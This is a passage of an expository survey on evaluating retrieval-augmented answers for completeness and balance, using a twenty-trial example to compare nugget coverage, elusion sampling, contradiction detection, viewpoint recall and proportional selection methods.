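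In Portuguese, Grok had the highest precision but the lowest F1, and Claude had the reverse. Santillana presents this reversal as the main finding, but it is the most extreme case, and Grok's precision was only 0.001 above GPT-5.5's and its F1 only 0.009 below Gemini's. In English, ranking by F1 instead of precision swapped Claude and Grok in the top two places and moved DeepSeek from last to third. The broader pattern is more convincing, because English precision ranged only from 0.82 to 0.90 while recall ranged from 0.42 to 0.84, so precision alone missed most of the difference between the models.

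A test on weather forecasts gave a similar result. It used 150 official US weather records in each language, and the most precise model was never the most complete. In English, Grok had the highest precision (0.945) but stated about half of the facts, while DeepSeek had the lowest precision (0.864) but stated 85 percent.

When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact that the racing data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Most of the fall came from Grok, which dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. This result needs replication, because it is strange for a request for more facts to lower recall so much, and Santillana warns elsewhere in the paper that a scoring program can record facts as missing when claim extraction fails. No people checked the scores, which correlated moderately (0.55) with an independent model's ratings.

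The key is complete only for the types of fact that the rules can recognise. One explanation mentioned a driver who wasn't in the supplied data and credited him with a swing in the championship, yet it got a perfect precision score because the checker had no category for such claims. For the types of fact the rules do recognise, the key can be used to measure omissions exactly, which is rarely possible with open questions.

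### Why coverage is not representativeness

The timing data consists of facts with no opposing sides, such as whether a driver stopped on lap 12, so an explanation that omits half of them is incomplete but not slanted. On a disputed question, the omitted evidence may all support one side, and a coverage score doesn't show whether it does.

The table scores five possible answers to the twenty-trial question, assuming that each reports its trials accurately.

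| Trials in the answer | Coverage of the pool | Favourable share (pool: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A: 4 favourable | 20% | 100% |
| Answer B: 1 favourable, 3 null | 20% | 25% |
| 5 favourable | 25% | 100% |
| 5 favourable, 5 null | 50% | 50% |
| 15 null | 75% | 0% |

Answers A and B have the same coverage, but only Answer B matches the pool's mix of results. Adding trial 5 to Answer A would raise its coverage above Answer B's without making it any less one-sided. An answer with five favourable and five null trials covers half of the pool but has twice the pool's share of favourable trials. Under the probabilities assumed earlier, the evidence in those ten trials would cancel out exactly for a reader who took them for a random sample, although the full pool counts against the treatment by about a million to 1.

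High coverage limits how far the favourable share can rise. An answer that covers *n* trials can contain at most five favourable ones, so their share can't exceed 5/*n*. Favourable trials could still be a majority in an answer that covers nine trials, but they could make up at most about 29 percent of one that covers 17, or 85 percent of the pool. A short answer won't cover nearly that many trials, so in practice coverage usually gives little protection against skew.

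Measuring recall separately for each side works better. If an answer includes a share *r_F* of the favourable trials and a share *r_N* of the null ones, then

favourable share of the answer = 5*r_F* / (5*r_F* + 15*r_N*).

The favourable share of the evidence equals the pool's 25 percent exactly when recall is the same for favourable and null trials (*r_F* = *r_N*). Answer B includes one of the five favourable trials and three of the fifteen null ones, which is 20 percent of each. The search behind Answer A found 80 percent of the favourable trials and 7 percent of the null ones, a difference that its overall evidence recall of 25 percent does not show.

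*Coverage, Not Averages* describes a related method for testing retrieval, called semantic stratification. It clusters documents by the people, places and other entities they mention, writes test queries for clusters that have none, and reports retrieval quality for each cluster. Retrievers with similar overall scores behaved very differently across clusters. The method would help a developer check whether a search tool fails on rare diseases, for example. It wouldn't reveal the skew in the twenty trials, because they all concern the same treatment and would probably fall in the same cluster. To find the skew, an evaluator would have to group the documents by their findings.

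*Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring proportions directly. It includes a reference graph of facts and conclusions for each of 300 complex questions. Its objectivity score depends on whether a report's level of certainty and distribution of evidence match those of the graph. If the graph contained all twenty trials, Answer A should score badly and Answer B should score well. But research agents collected the material for the graphs, and although experts then corrected and extended them, a graph could still omit evidence the agents missed. Objectivity is also only one of four components of the overall score, so a report could partly offset a poor result by covering more of the graph.

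### Who writes the list

A nugget can describe either a single finding or the balance of evidence. For example, "Most trials found no effect" is a valid nugget, and Answer A would fail it. So whether a coverage score detects the skew depends on who writes the nuggets and which documents they have read. The table compares four possible nugget lists under strict matching. The last column is for an answer that reports trials 1, 2, 3 and 6.

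| Nuggets on the list | Answer A | Answer B | Three favourable, one null |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result of each of the 20 trials | 4/20 | 4/20 | 4/20 |
| Some trials found a benefit | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Some trials found a benefit; some found none | 1/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Most trials found no effect | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |

The third list separates A from B, but an answer that reverses the proportions would also get full marks on it. Answer B fails the last list because it reports four trials and doesn't say what most of the twenty found. The clearest kind of answer, one stating that 5 of the 20 trials found a benefit, would pass. But only someone who had counted all twenty trials, or read a review that had counted them, could write this nugget. Someone who had seen only the five reports behind Answer A might instead write "Most trials found a benefit" and mark it vital.

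TREC's method could produce something like the third list. When a model extracts nuggets from twenty trial reports and merges duplicates, it may reduce fifteen null results to one nugget and five favourable results to another. The merged list would be shorter and easier to use, but it would no longer show the proportion of null to favourable results. An assessor could restore that information while editing if the pooled passages included enough of the trials to show it.

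Another TREC track is more lenient towards one-sided answers. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), a nugget can have several acceptable answers, and a report gets full credit for any one of them. If the nugget were "What did trials of the treatment find?", with "a benefit" and "no benefit" as acceptable answers, Answer A would score 1/1. The track also requires a report to ground each nugget in its citations, so it combines coverage with a check for support.

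Language models write many of these lists, and *Insider Knowledge* (2026) warns that a capable RAG system can reproduce or approximate nuggets that another model wrote, even if people filtered them afterwards. Several of Zendel and colleagues' systems begin by having a model list up to eight requirements for the answer. This is a reasonable way to plan a report, but the requirements and the hidden nuggets may omit the same topics. If neither list includes null trials, the answer can leave them out and still score well.

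Huang and colleagues tested how much scores depend on which model writes the list. They rebuilt ten of DRBench Pro's cases with Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude Opus 4.8 and scored the same four systems on both versions. Claude Opus 5's average fell from 56.8 to 40.2 percent, and the others fell by similar amounts. Claude Opus 5's average rank went from 1.2 on the original cases to 1.8 on Kimi's, while Grok 4.5's went from 2.5 to 1.9, leaving them almost level. Ten cases are too few to prove that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured a related model, but the scores differ so much between the two lists that it is hard to treat either percentage as the share of relevant knowledge that a report contains.

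In an online discussion of *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, a reader argued that a coverage score can be trusted only if the list comes from a source independent of the system under test. Race data meets that condition. A list written by a language model may not, and the reader argued that the list itself then has the blind spot.

### Estimating what a search missed

Evaluators can also estimate how much evidence is missing without listing it. Lawyers face this problem in discovery, when they must hand over every relevant document from an archive too large to read in full. After the search, they run an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the documents the search did not return.

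Suppose a search leaves 10,000 documents unretrieved, and a random sample of 300 contains nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the 10,000 were relevant, the chance of drawing none would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the unretrieved documents, or 100 of them, are relevant. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates the 1 percent limit.

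Whether 100 missed documents is a good result depends on how many the search found. If it found 900, it has at least 90 percent of the evidence. If it found 20, the bound guarantees only 17 percent. Reviews of research usually look more like the second case, because relevant studies are rare. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, show what rarity does to ordinary accuracy scores. In one set of about 4,500 articles, of which 172 were relevant, a model that rejected every article was 96 percent accurate. They recommend reporting lost evidence, the share of relevant studies that a screening model rejects:

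lost evidence = relevant studies rejected / all relevant studies = 1 − recall.

That model lost all the relevant studies, while a model with a lower accuracy of 92 percent lost 52 percent of them. In a larger example with 9,695 articles, the most accurate model lost 63.3 percent of the relevant studies, while the best model on a score that weights missed studies ten times as heavily as false alarms lost 5.8 percent. Madeyski and colleagues could calculate these figures because people had already labelled every article. An elusion test requires labels only for the sample, but its estimate is less precise.

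In the example of the twenty trials, if the fourteen null trials missed by the search behind Answer A were scattered among 10,000 unretrieved documents, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 65 percent of the time. An evaluator would have to read about 1,900 randomly chosen documents to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Sampling is much more effective when it targets the documents most likely to contain missed evidence. If all fourteen trials were among the 500 documents ranked just below the cutoff, a sample of 300 from those 500 would contain about eight of them. A smaller sample from the rest of the collection could check that it contained little relevant evidence. Very large collections have to be narrowed in some way. The 2026 TREC collection has about 563 million documents, so finding no relevant documents in a sample of 300 would only rule out a total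 above about 5.6 million. On the open web, nobody has a full list of documents to sample from.

An elusion test measures missing evidence but not its direction. To extend it, reviewers would label each relevant document in the sample as favourable, null or mixed. Suppose a search found 80 favourable studies and 20 null ones, and a sample of 300 from the other 10,000 documents turned up one favourable study and eight null ones. Scaling up by 10,000/300 suggests that the search missed about 33 favourable and 267 null studies. The favourable share of the whole pool would then be

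(80 + 33) / (100 + 300) ≈ 28 percent,

compared with 80 percent of the studies that the search found. Nine studies are a small basis for this estimate. Combining the extremes of a 95 percent interval for each side gives a range from about 13 to 66 percent. But even the top of that range is well below 80, so the sample would be enough to show that the search was skewed, though not by how much.

Finding nothing relevant in the 300 sampled documents would also limit the possible skew, because the search would then probably have missed at most 100 studies. Even if it had missed 100 and all were null, 80 of the 200 studies in the pool, or 40 percent, would still be favourable. The labels would need checking too, since a reviewer who labels "did not reach statistical significance" as mixed in some reports and null in others could create or hide a difference.

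*SeekerGym* (2026) comes closest to estimating completeness without an answer key, but like TREC RAG, DR³-Eval and DRBench Pro, it takes no such samples from the documents a system left behind. It has research agents judge how complete their own searches are, on material from 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning. Because the agents' guesses were imperfect, the researchers compared them with true completeness on questions where they knew the answer, and used the typical errors to put a calibrated range around each new guess. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees how often the range will contain the true value if the new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. An agent could use the range to decide when to stop searching. But a search that is 60 percent complete could have found evidence evenly from both sides or almost entirely from one, and the agent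 would report the same range in either case.

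## Checks for contrary evidence, other viewpoints and omitted context

Some researchers check directly for contrary material rather than estimating how much evidence is missing. They mark passages that contradict an answer, count the viewpoints it covers, or compare a short text with its fuller source. These checks differ mainly in where the contrary material comes from: the retrieved passages, a new search, a list of viewpoints or a complete source.

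### Marking contradiction as well as support

Most citation tools mark only support, so a sentence that a source contradicts looks the same as one that no source mentions. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, compare every sentence *r* in an answer with every sentence *s* in the retrieved text and give each pair a value:

φ(*r*, *s*) = +1 if *s* supports *r*, −1 if *s* contradicts *r*, and 0 if *s* is irrelevant to *r*.

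The values form a table with a row for each answer sentence and a column for each source sentence. An answer sentence whose row contains both +1 and −1 is disputed, but a support metric could count it simply as supported.

Chu and colleagues built a test set from 700 human-written answers and the documents they cited. Annotators found 4,565 supporting pairs but only 94 contradicting ones, perhaps because writers mostly cite documents that agree with them. The researchers therefore had people write another 3,246 contradictions. On the test portion, eTracer's model had an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100 for finding contradictions, while a version that processed only one pair of sentences at a time scored 70.0. Of the 24 natural contradictions in that portion, eTracer found 18 and the other version found one. But eTracer's score fell to 70.4 when the researchers shuffled the source sentences, so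 it might do worse on text that a search tool has cut into fragments.

They also tested whether the labels help readers. Thirty people read answers beside their sources and decided for each of 35 sentences whether to include it as written. Twenty of the sentences had both supporting and contradicting evidence, and the correct decision was to leave them out. Each participant used all three kinds of display, on different answers.

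| Display | Contradicted sentences correctly left out |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 27.9% |
| Supporting passages in green | 23.4% |
| Supporting passages in green, contradicting ones in red | 51.9% |

The researchers had preregistered the comparison between the last two displays, committing to it before they collected the data. The difference was large (0.82 standard deviations) and unlikely to be due to chance. The abstract reports this effect size for the comparison with no highlights, but the results section shows that it belongs to the preregistered comparison.

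Green highlights alone did not help readers notice conflicts. Chu and colleagues suspect that the highlights even give a false sense of completeness, but the drop from 27.9 to 23.4 percent could easily be chance. Human annotators made the highlights, so the study shows what accurate labels can achieve, whereas a working tool would make mistakes. Even with accurate labels, participants accepted nearly half of the contradicted sentences.

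eTracer can mark contradictions only in the text it receives. In the twenty-trial example, the report of trial 6 doesn't contradict "Trial 1 found a benefit", so Answer A would have four supported sentences and no contradicted ones. If the answer had said "The treatment works", a reader might see four reports in green and one in red, although the pool has three null trials for every favourable one.

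### A new search for contradicting articles

A new search can find evidence that the first one missed. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, describe a task that requires a new search. Teams received 194 sentences from expert-edited answers to 40 health questions, along with articles already known to support them. One example was the claim that stress management, such as meditation or an hour with a dog, can lower the hormone cortisol. For each sentence, systems searched 26.8 million PubMed abstracts and could return up to three new supporting articles and up to three contradicting ones. Teams were told that contradicting articles were more important and should be listed first.

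For ten of the questions, experts checked one run from each of the seven teams and one from the organisers' baseline system. They labelled 244 abstracts as supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant. Because they could not check every article, they used a lenient form of recall, which gives a sentence full credit if the system found at least one correct article.

The best precision for supporting articles was 68.3 percent, counting partial support. For contradicting articles, the best precision was 8.3 percent and the best recall was 10 percent, both from the baseline. With only ten questions, success on just one could produce that recall. A language model also graded all the runs, and its best F1 scores were 67.7 for support and 15.7 for contradiction. The ranking on contradictions is uncertain because the language model rated the baseline below several systems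 that the experts had rated lower than the baseline.

The low scores may partly reflect how few contradictions there were to find. The sentences came from answers that experts had edited, and some state basic facts, such as that cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis. Under the track's formula, a sentence with no contradicting article scores zero for contradiction recall. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many of the 244 abstracts contradicted a sentence, so the highest achievable score is unclear.

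*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) explains why searches miss contradictions. Search tools rank documents by how closely they match the topic, and "the biomarker is associated with the disease" and "the biomarker is not associated with the disease" have nearly the same topic. The GE HealthCare team tested several methods on 188 scientific claims with known supporting or contradicting abstracts. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always correct and 0.5 if the first correct result is always second.

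| Method | Supporting articles | Contradicting articles |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 combined with a learned search model | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Learned search with 25 negated queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Learned search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

Searching with negated queries, which used phrases such as "fails to show", was the worst method for finding contradictions. It also ranked its results by a different formula, which may have caused part of its failure. The filter keeps only sentences with explicit negative wording, such as "no evidence of", before a classifier looks for contradictions. Sahoo and colleagues blame learned search for losing the meaning of negation, but learned search with the filter did slightly better than BM25 at finding contradictions. The filter therefore seems to matter more than the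 search method.

The team entered the BM25 version in BioGen, where it found contradictions with 5.0 percent precision and 6.7 percent recall, as judged by the experts. These measures aren't directly comparable with reciprocal rank, and the collection was about 5,000 times larger than the 5,183 abstracts used in development.

In BioGen's other task, systems write short answers with citations, and a contradicting citation counts as a fault, as it does in citation precision. A system can get a perfect score on this measure without looking for contrary evidence. Sahoo and colleagues ran out of time to add their contradiction search to their system for this task, so GPT-4o wrote the answers from documents that the support search had returned. In the automatic evaluation, 98.8 percent of sentences had a supporting citation, and no citation contradicted its sentence. The researchers attribute the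 absence of contradicting citations to precise evidence selection, but this result doesn't show whether the answers left out contrary studies.

In the twenty-trial example, a search for evidence against "The treatment works" could find some of the fourteen null trials that the first search missed. But with a limit of three articles per side, the result could be three favourable trials and three null ones.

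### Counting viewpoints

Many disputed questions have viewpoints that are more than a claim and its negation. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, test whether a search covers all of the viewpoints on a list. Their benchmark has 3,208 questions from debate sites, surveys and a collection of opposing arguments, with an average of 2.3 viewpoints each. Most lists have one supporting and one opposing statement, many of them written by GPT-4. The main score for a question with *m* viewpoints and *k* retrieved documents is

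MRecall@*k* = 1 if the documents contain all *m* viewpoints, and 0 otherwise.

If there are more viewpoints than the *k* documents, *k* different viewpoints are enough. A language model decides whether a document contains a viewpoint, which is difficult even for people. When the researchers labelled the same examples, their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The best search tool covered every listed viewpoint in its top five documents for 39.5 percent of questions when it searched a large snapshot of the web. With Wikipedia, that figure fell to 17.9 percent. On the web snapshot, 67 percent of the retrieved documents contained at least one listed viewpoint, so the search often found relevant documents but missed a viewpoint. Penalising documents that resemble ones already chosen helped in some settings, as did having GPT-4 list possible viewpoints and searching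 for each.

DebateQA, another 2024 benchmark, scores how well models' written answers cover different viewpoints. This resembles nugget recall, but with a list of opinions instead of facts. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) combines the two ideas by pairing each of 2,975 nuggets with a negated version. The benchmark spans 284 topics and about 63,000 pairs of edited documents. Topics and names stay the same within a pair, so if a search tool treats the two versions differently, the negation should be the cause. This makes the benchmark a good test of whether a tool would find trial 1 but miss a nearly identical report with a null result, although edited documents can't show how often that happens with real ones.

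The search behind Answer A would get a perfect MRecall score, because trial 6 is enough to represent the view that the treatment doesn't work. Answer A itself would fail because it leaves trial 6 out, but adding one sentence about that trial would make it pass. The same sentence would be enough to avoid DeepTRACE's one-sided flag.

### True statements that mislead

Fact-checkers call statements that mislead without being false half-truths. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's digital census. The claim omits that the government would supply the gadgets, so nobody would have to buy one.

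The researchers trained a classifier to label political claims as true, half-true or false, using more than 12,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Its F1 score was 0.82, but its input included one or two sentences from the fact-checker's explanation as well as the claim. One extract begins "However, the ad exaggerates" and then gives the missing context. The classifier therefore identifies a half-truth after a person has found what is missing, which is usually the harder part.

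*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a complete news story in place of the fact-checker's explanation. Its benchmark, MM-Misleading, contains 6,000 news previews like those on social media, each with a headline and an image. A model first describes what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, then from the full article. It labels the preview misleading if the two conclusions differ substantially about what happened, why it happened or what it means. One preview presents an immigration operation as a crackdown on lawbreakers, while the article emphasises public concern about aggressive treatment of ordinary immigrants.

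Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labelled the previews independently, and the researchers kept only those that both models labelled the same way. Human checkers agreed with more than 94 percent of the labels in the test set. Because the filter removes ambiguous cases, ordinary previews would probably be harder to judge. The table gives results for three of the systems.

| System | Misleading previews detected | Fair previews passed | Overall accuracy |
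|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% | 86% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 84% | 86% |

The smallest model missed more than half of the misleading previews even with the article available. OMGuard is the same model after training on explanations of how previews mislead. It detected more misleading previews than any other model, but it also raised false alarms on 16 percent of fair ones. After detecting a misleading preview, it can suggest a new headline with at most three extra words. Li and colleagues found that most of the problems came from a local omission, such as missing background, but that some came from the image and could not be fixed by changing the headline.

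A judge could use this method to distinguish the two answers in the twenty-trial example by comparing the impression each gives with a review of all twenty trials. A reader of Answer A would probably expect the treatment to work, but a reader of the review would not, so the judge should flag Answer A. Answer B would leave an impression similar to the review's. The preview method depends on what an answer suggests, which AIS deliberately excludes.

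The method needs the whole source so that the judge can compare the impression it gives with the impression from the part. If the judge had only the five reports used for Answer A, four of them favourable, the answer would seem a fair summary. In the news benchmark, each preview has one known article to compare it with. A retrieval-augmented answer has no equivalent unless someone has already reviewed the evidence. Even an article can leave out relevant evidence. If a reporter covered only the five favourable trials, an equally favourable headline would pass the check.

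When no complete account is available, related texts can supply some of the missing context. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, which looks for what a news item leaves out by comparing it with similar items from the preceding days. A language model suggests why the item might have omitted something, whether to summarise harmlessly or to shift blame. OmiGraph improved misinformation detectors' F1 scores by an average of 5.4 percent on two datasets, one English and one Chinese. Those datasets record whether an item is misinformation, so the gain doesn't show how often the method identified a real omission. The comparison items could also share the omission, for instance if several outlets rewrote the same press release about trial 1.

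### Equal or proportional space

An answer that includes both sides still has to divide its space between them. The simplest rule is to treat them equally, as Yang and colleagues do with their quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. *Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (2019), which introduced a dataset of claims and perspectives, argues that presenting every view may be impractical, but that a small, diverse set could reduce selection bias.

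Giving each side equal space does not require knowing how much evidence each has. It also limits the influence of volume, since a campaign that publishes a hundred articles gets no more room than its opponents. Equal space suits questions about values. The number of articles for and against banning bottled water is a poor guide to whether a city should ban it, so the best arguments on each side may help a reader more.

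Giving equal space to both results would create false balance in the case of the twenty trials. Citing two favourable and two null trials would suggest an even split, when there are three null trials for every favourable one. In 2004, Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff described the same problem in US newspaper coverage of climate change, much of which gave roughly equal attention to human and natural explanations of warming.

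Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, argue that when users ask what people think, the answer should give each view space in proportion to how many people hold it. They imagine a hotel where 60 percent of reviewers are satisfied and 40 percent complain about noise. A search that favours the majority could produce a summary that omits the complaints, even though every claim in it comes from a real review. An even split would also be wrong, because the user wants to know the proportions.

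WARP sorts reviews into seven levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and selects a set whose mix is close to a target. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein-1 distance:

*W*₁ = Σ |CDF_selected − CDF_target| × spacing between levels,

where CDF is the share of reviews at or below a given level, and the sum runs over every level except the highest. Replacing a strongly positive review with a strongly negative one therefore costs more than replacing it with a mildly positive one. With only two levels, null and favourable, set one unit apart, the distance is just the difference between the null share of the selection and that of the target. Answer A is 0.75 from the pool, an answer with two trials on each side is 0.25 away, and Answer B is at 0.

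On hotel reviews, WARP cut the average distance from 13.6 with an ordinary search to 2.8, with levels set 10 units apart. Removing reviews of other hotels, which made up most of the ordinary results, reduced the distance by 46 percent, and matching the target reduced the remainder by 63 percent. Language models then compared answers written from five documents each. They chose WARP's answer in 51 of 156 comparisons and the ordinary search's in 8, and the rest were ties.

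WARP's advantage over a method that spreads its selection across different opinions also depended on the criterion. WARP did better by 8 percentage points when the judges considered whether an answer reflected how common each view was, but the two were about level when the judges considered only whether all the views appeared.

How well proportional selection represents the evidence depends on its target. Thakur and colleagues describe the target as an input, not as a claim about the true population, and by default it comes from the collection. Suppose journals had published the twenty trials selectively, as in the earlier example, leaving nine favourable reports and one null report. The target share of favourable reports would then be 0.90. Selecting four favourable reports would miss that target by 0.10, while selecting three favourable reports and the null one would miss it by 0.15. The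 method would therefore choose the four favourable reports and drop the only published sign of a null result. Stating the count, "nine of ten published reports found a benefit", would at least keep the null report visible.

Counting also gives every study equal weight, whatever its size. If the five favourable trials had 1,000 patients each and the fifteen null ones had 100 each, the favourable trials would make up a quarter of the trials but include 77 percent of the patients. Counting can also include the same trial more than once when reports aren't independent. If the fifteen null reports were repeated publications of three trials, the real count would be five favourable trials to three null ones. At the earlier probabilities, the evidence would then support the treatment by 16 to 1 instead of counting against it by a million to 1.

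A minority of studies can even be right because of how the studies work. Suppose all twenty trials are small, so that each has only a 25 percent chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5 percent chance of reporting a false one. If the treatment works, about five of the twenty should find a benefit, and if it doesn't, one or none probably will. The likelihood ratio for five favourable and fifteen null trials is

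(0.25 / 0.025)⁵ × (0.75 / 0.975)¹⁵ ≈ 1,950,

or nearly 2,000 to 1 in favour of the treatment, even though three quarters of the trials found nothing. Someone who merely counted results would reach the opposite conclusion. This is one reason why meta-analysts pool the measured effects instead of counting which trials succeeded.

For a question like this, an answer should give the count and whatever a reader needs to interpret it, such as "5 of 20 trials found a benefit, but most were too small to detect one reliably". BioGen's sample answer on tonsils and misaligned teeth comes fairly close. It says most studies link enlarged tonsils and adenoids to misalignment, then cites another study that found tonsil size was not a risk factor. But it doesn't give the number of studies, their size or their quality, so a reader can't tell how much weight to give the contrary study.
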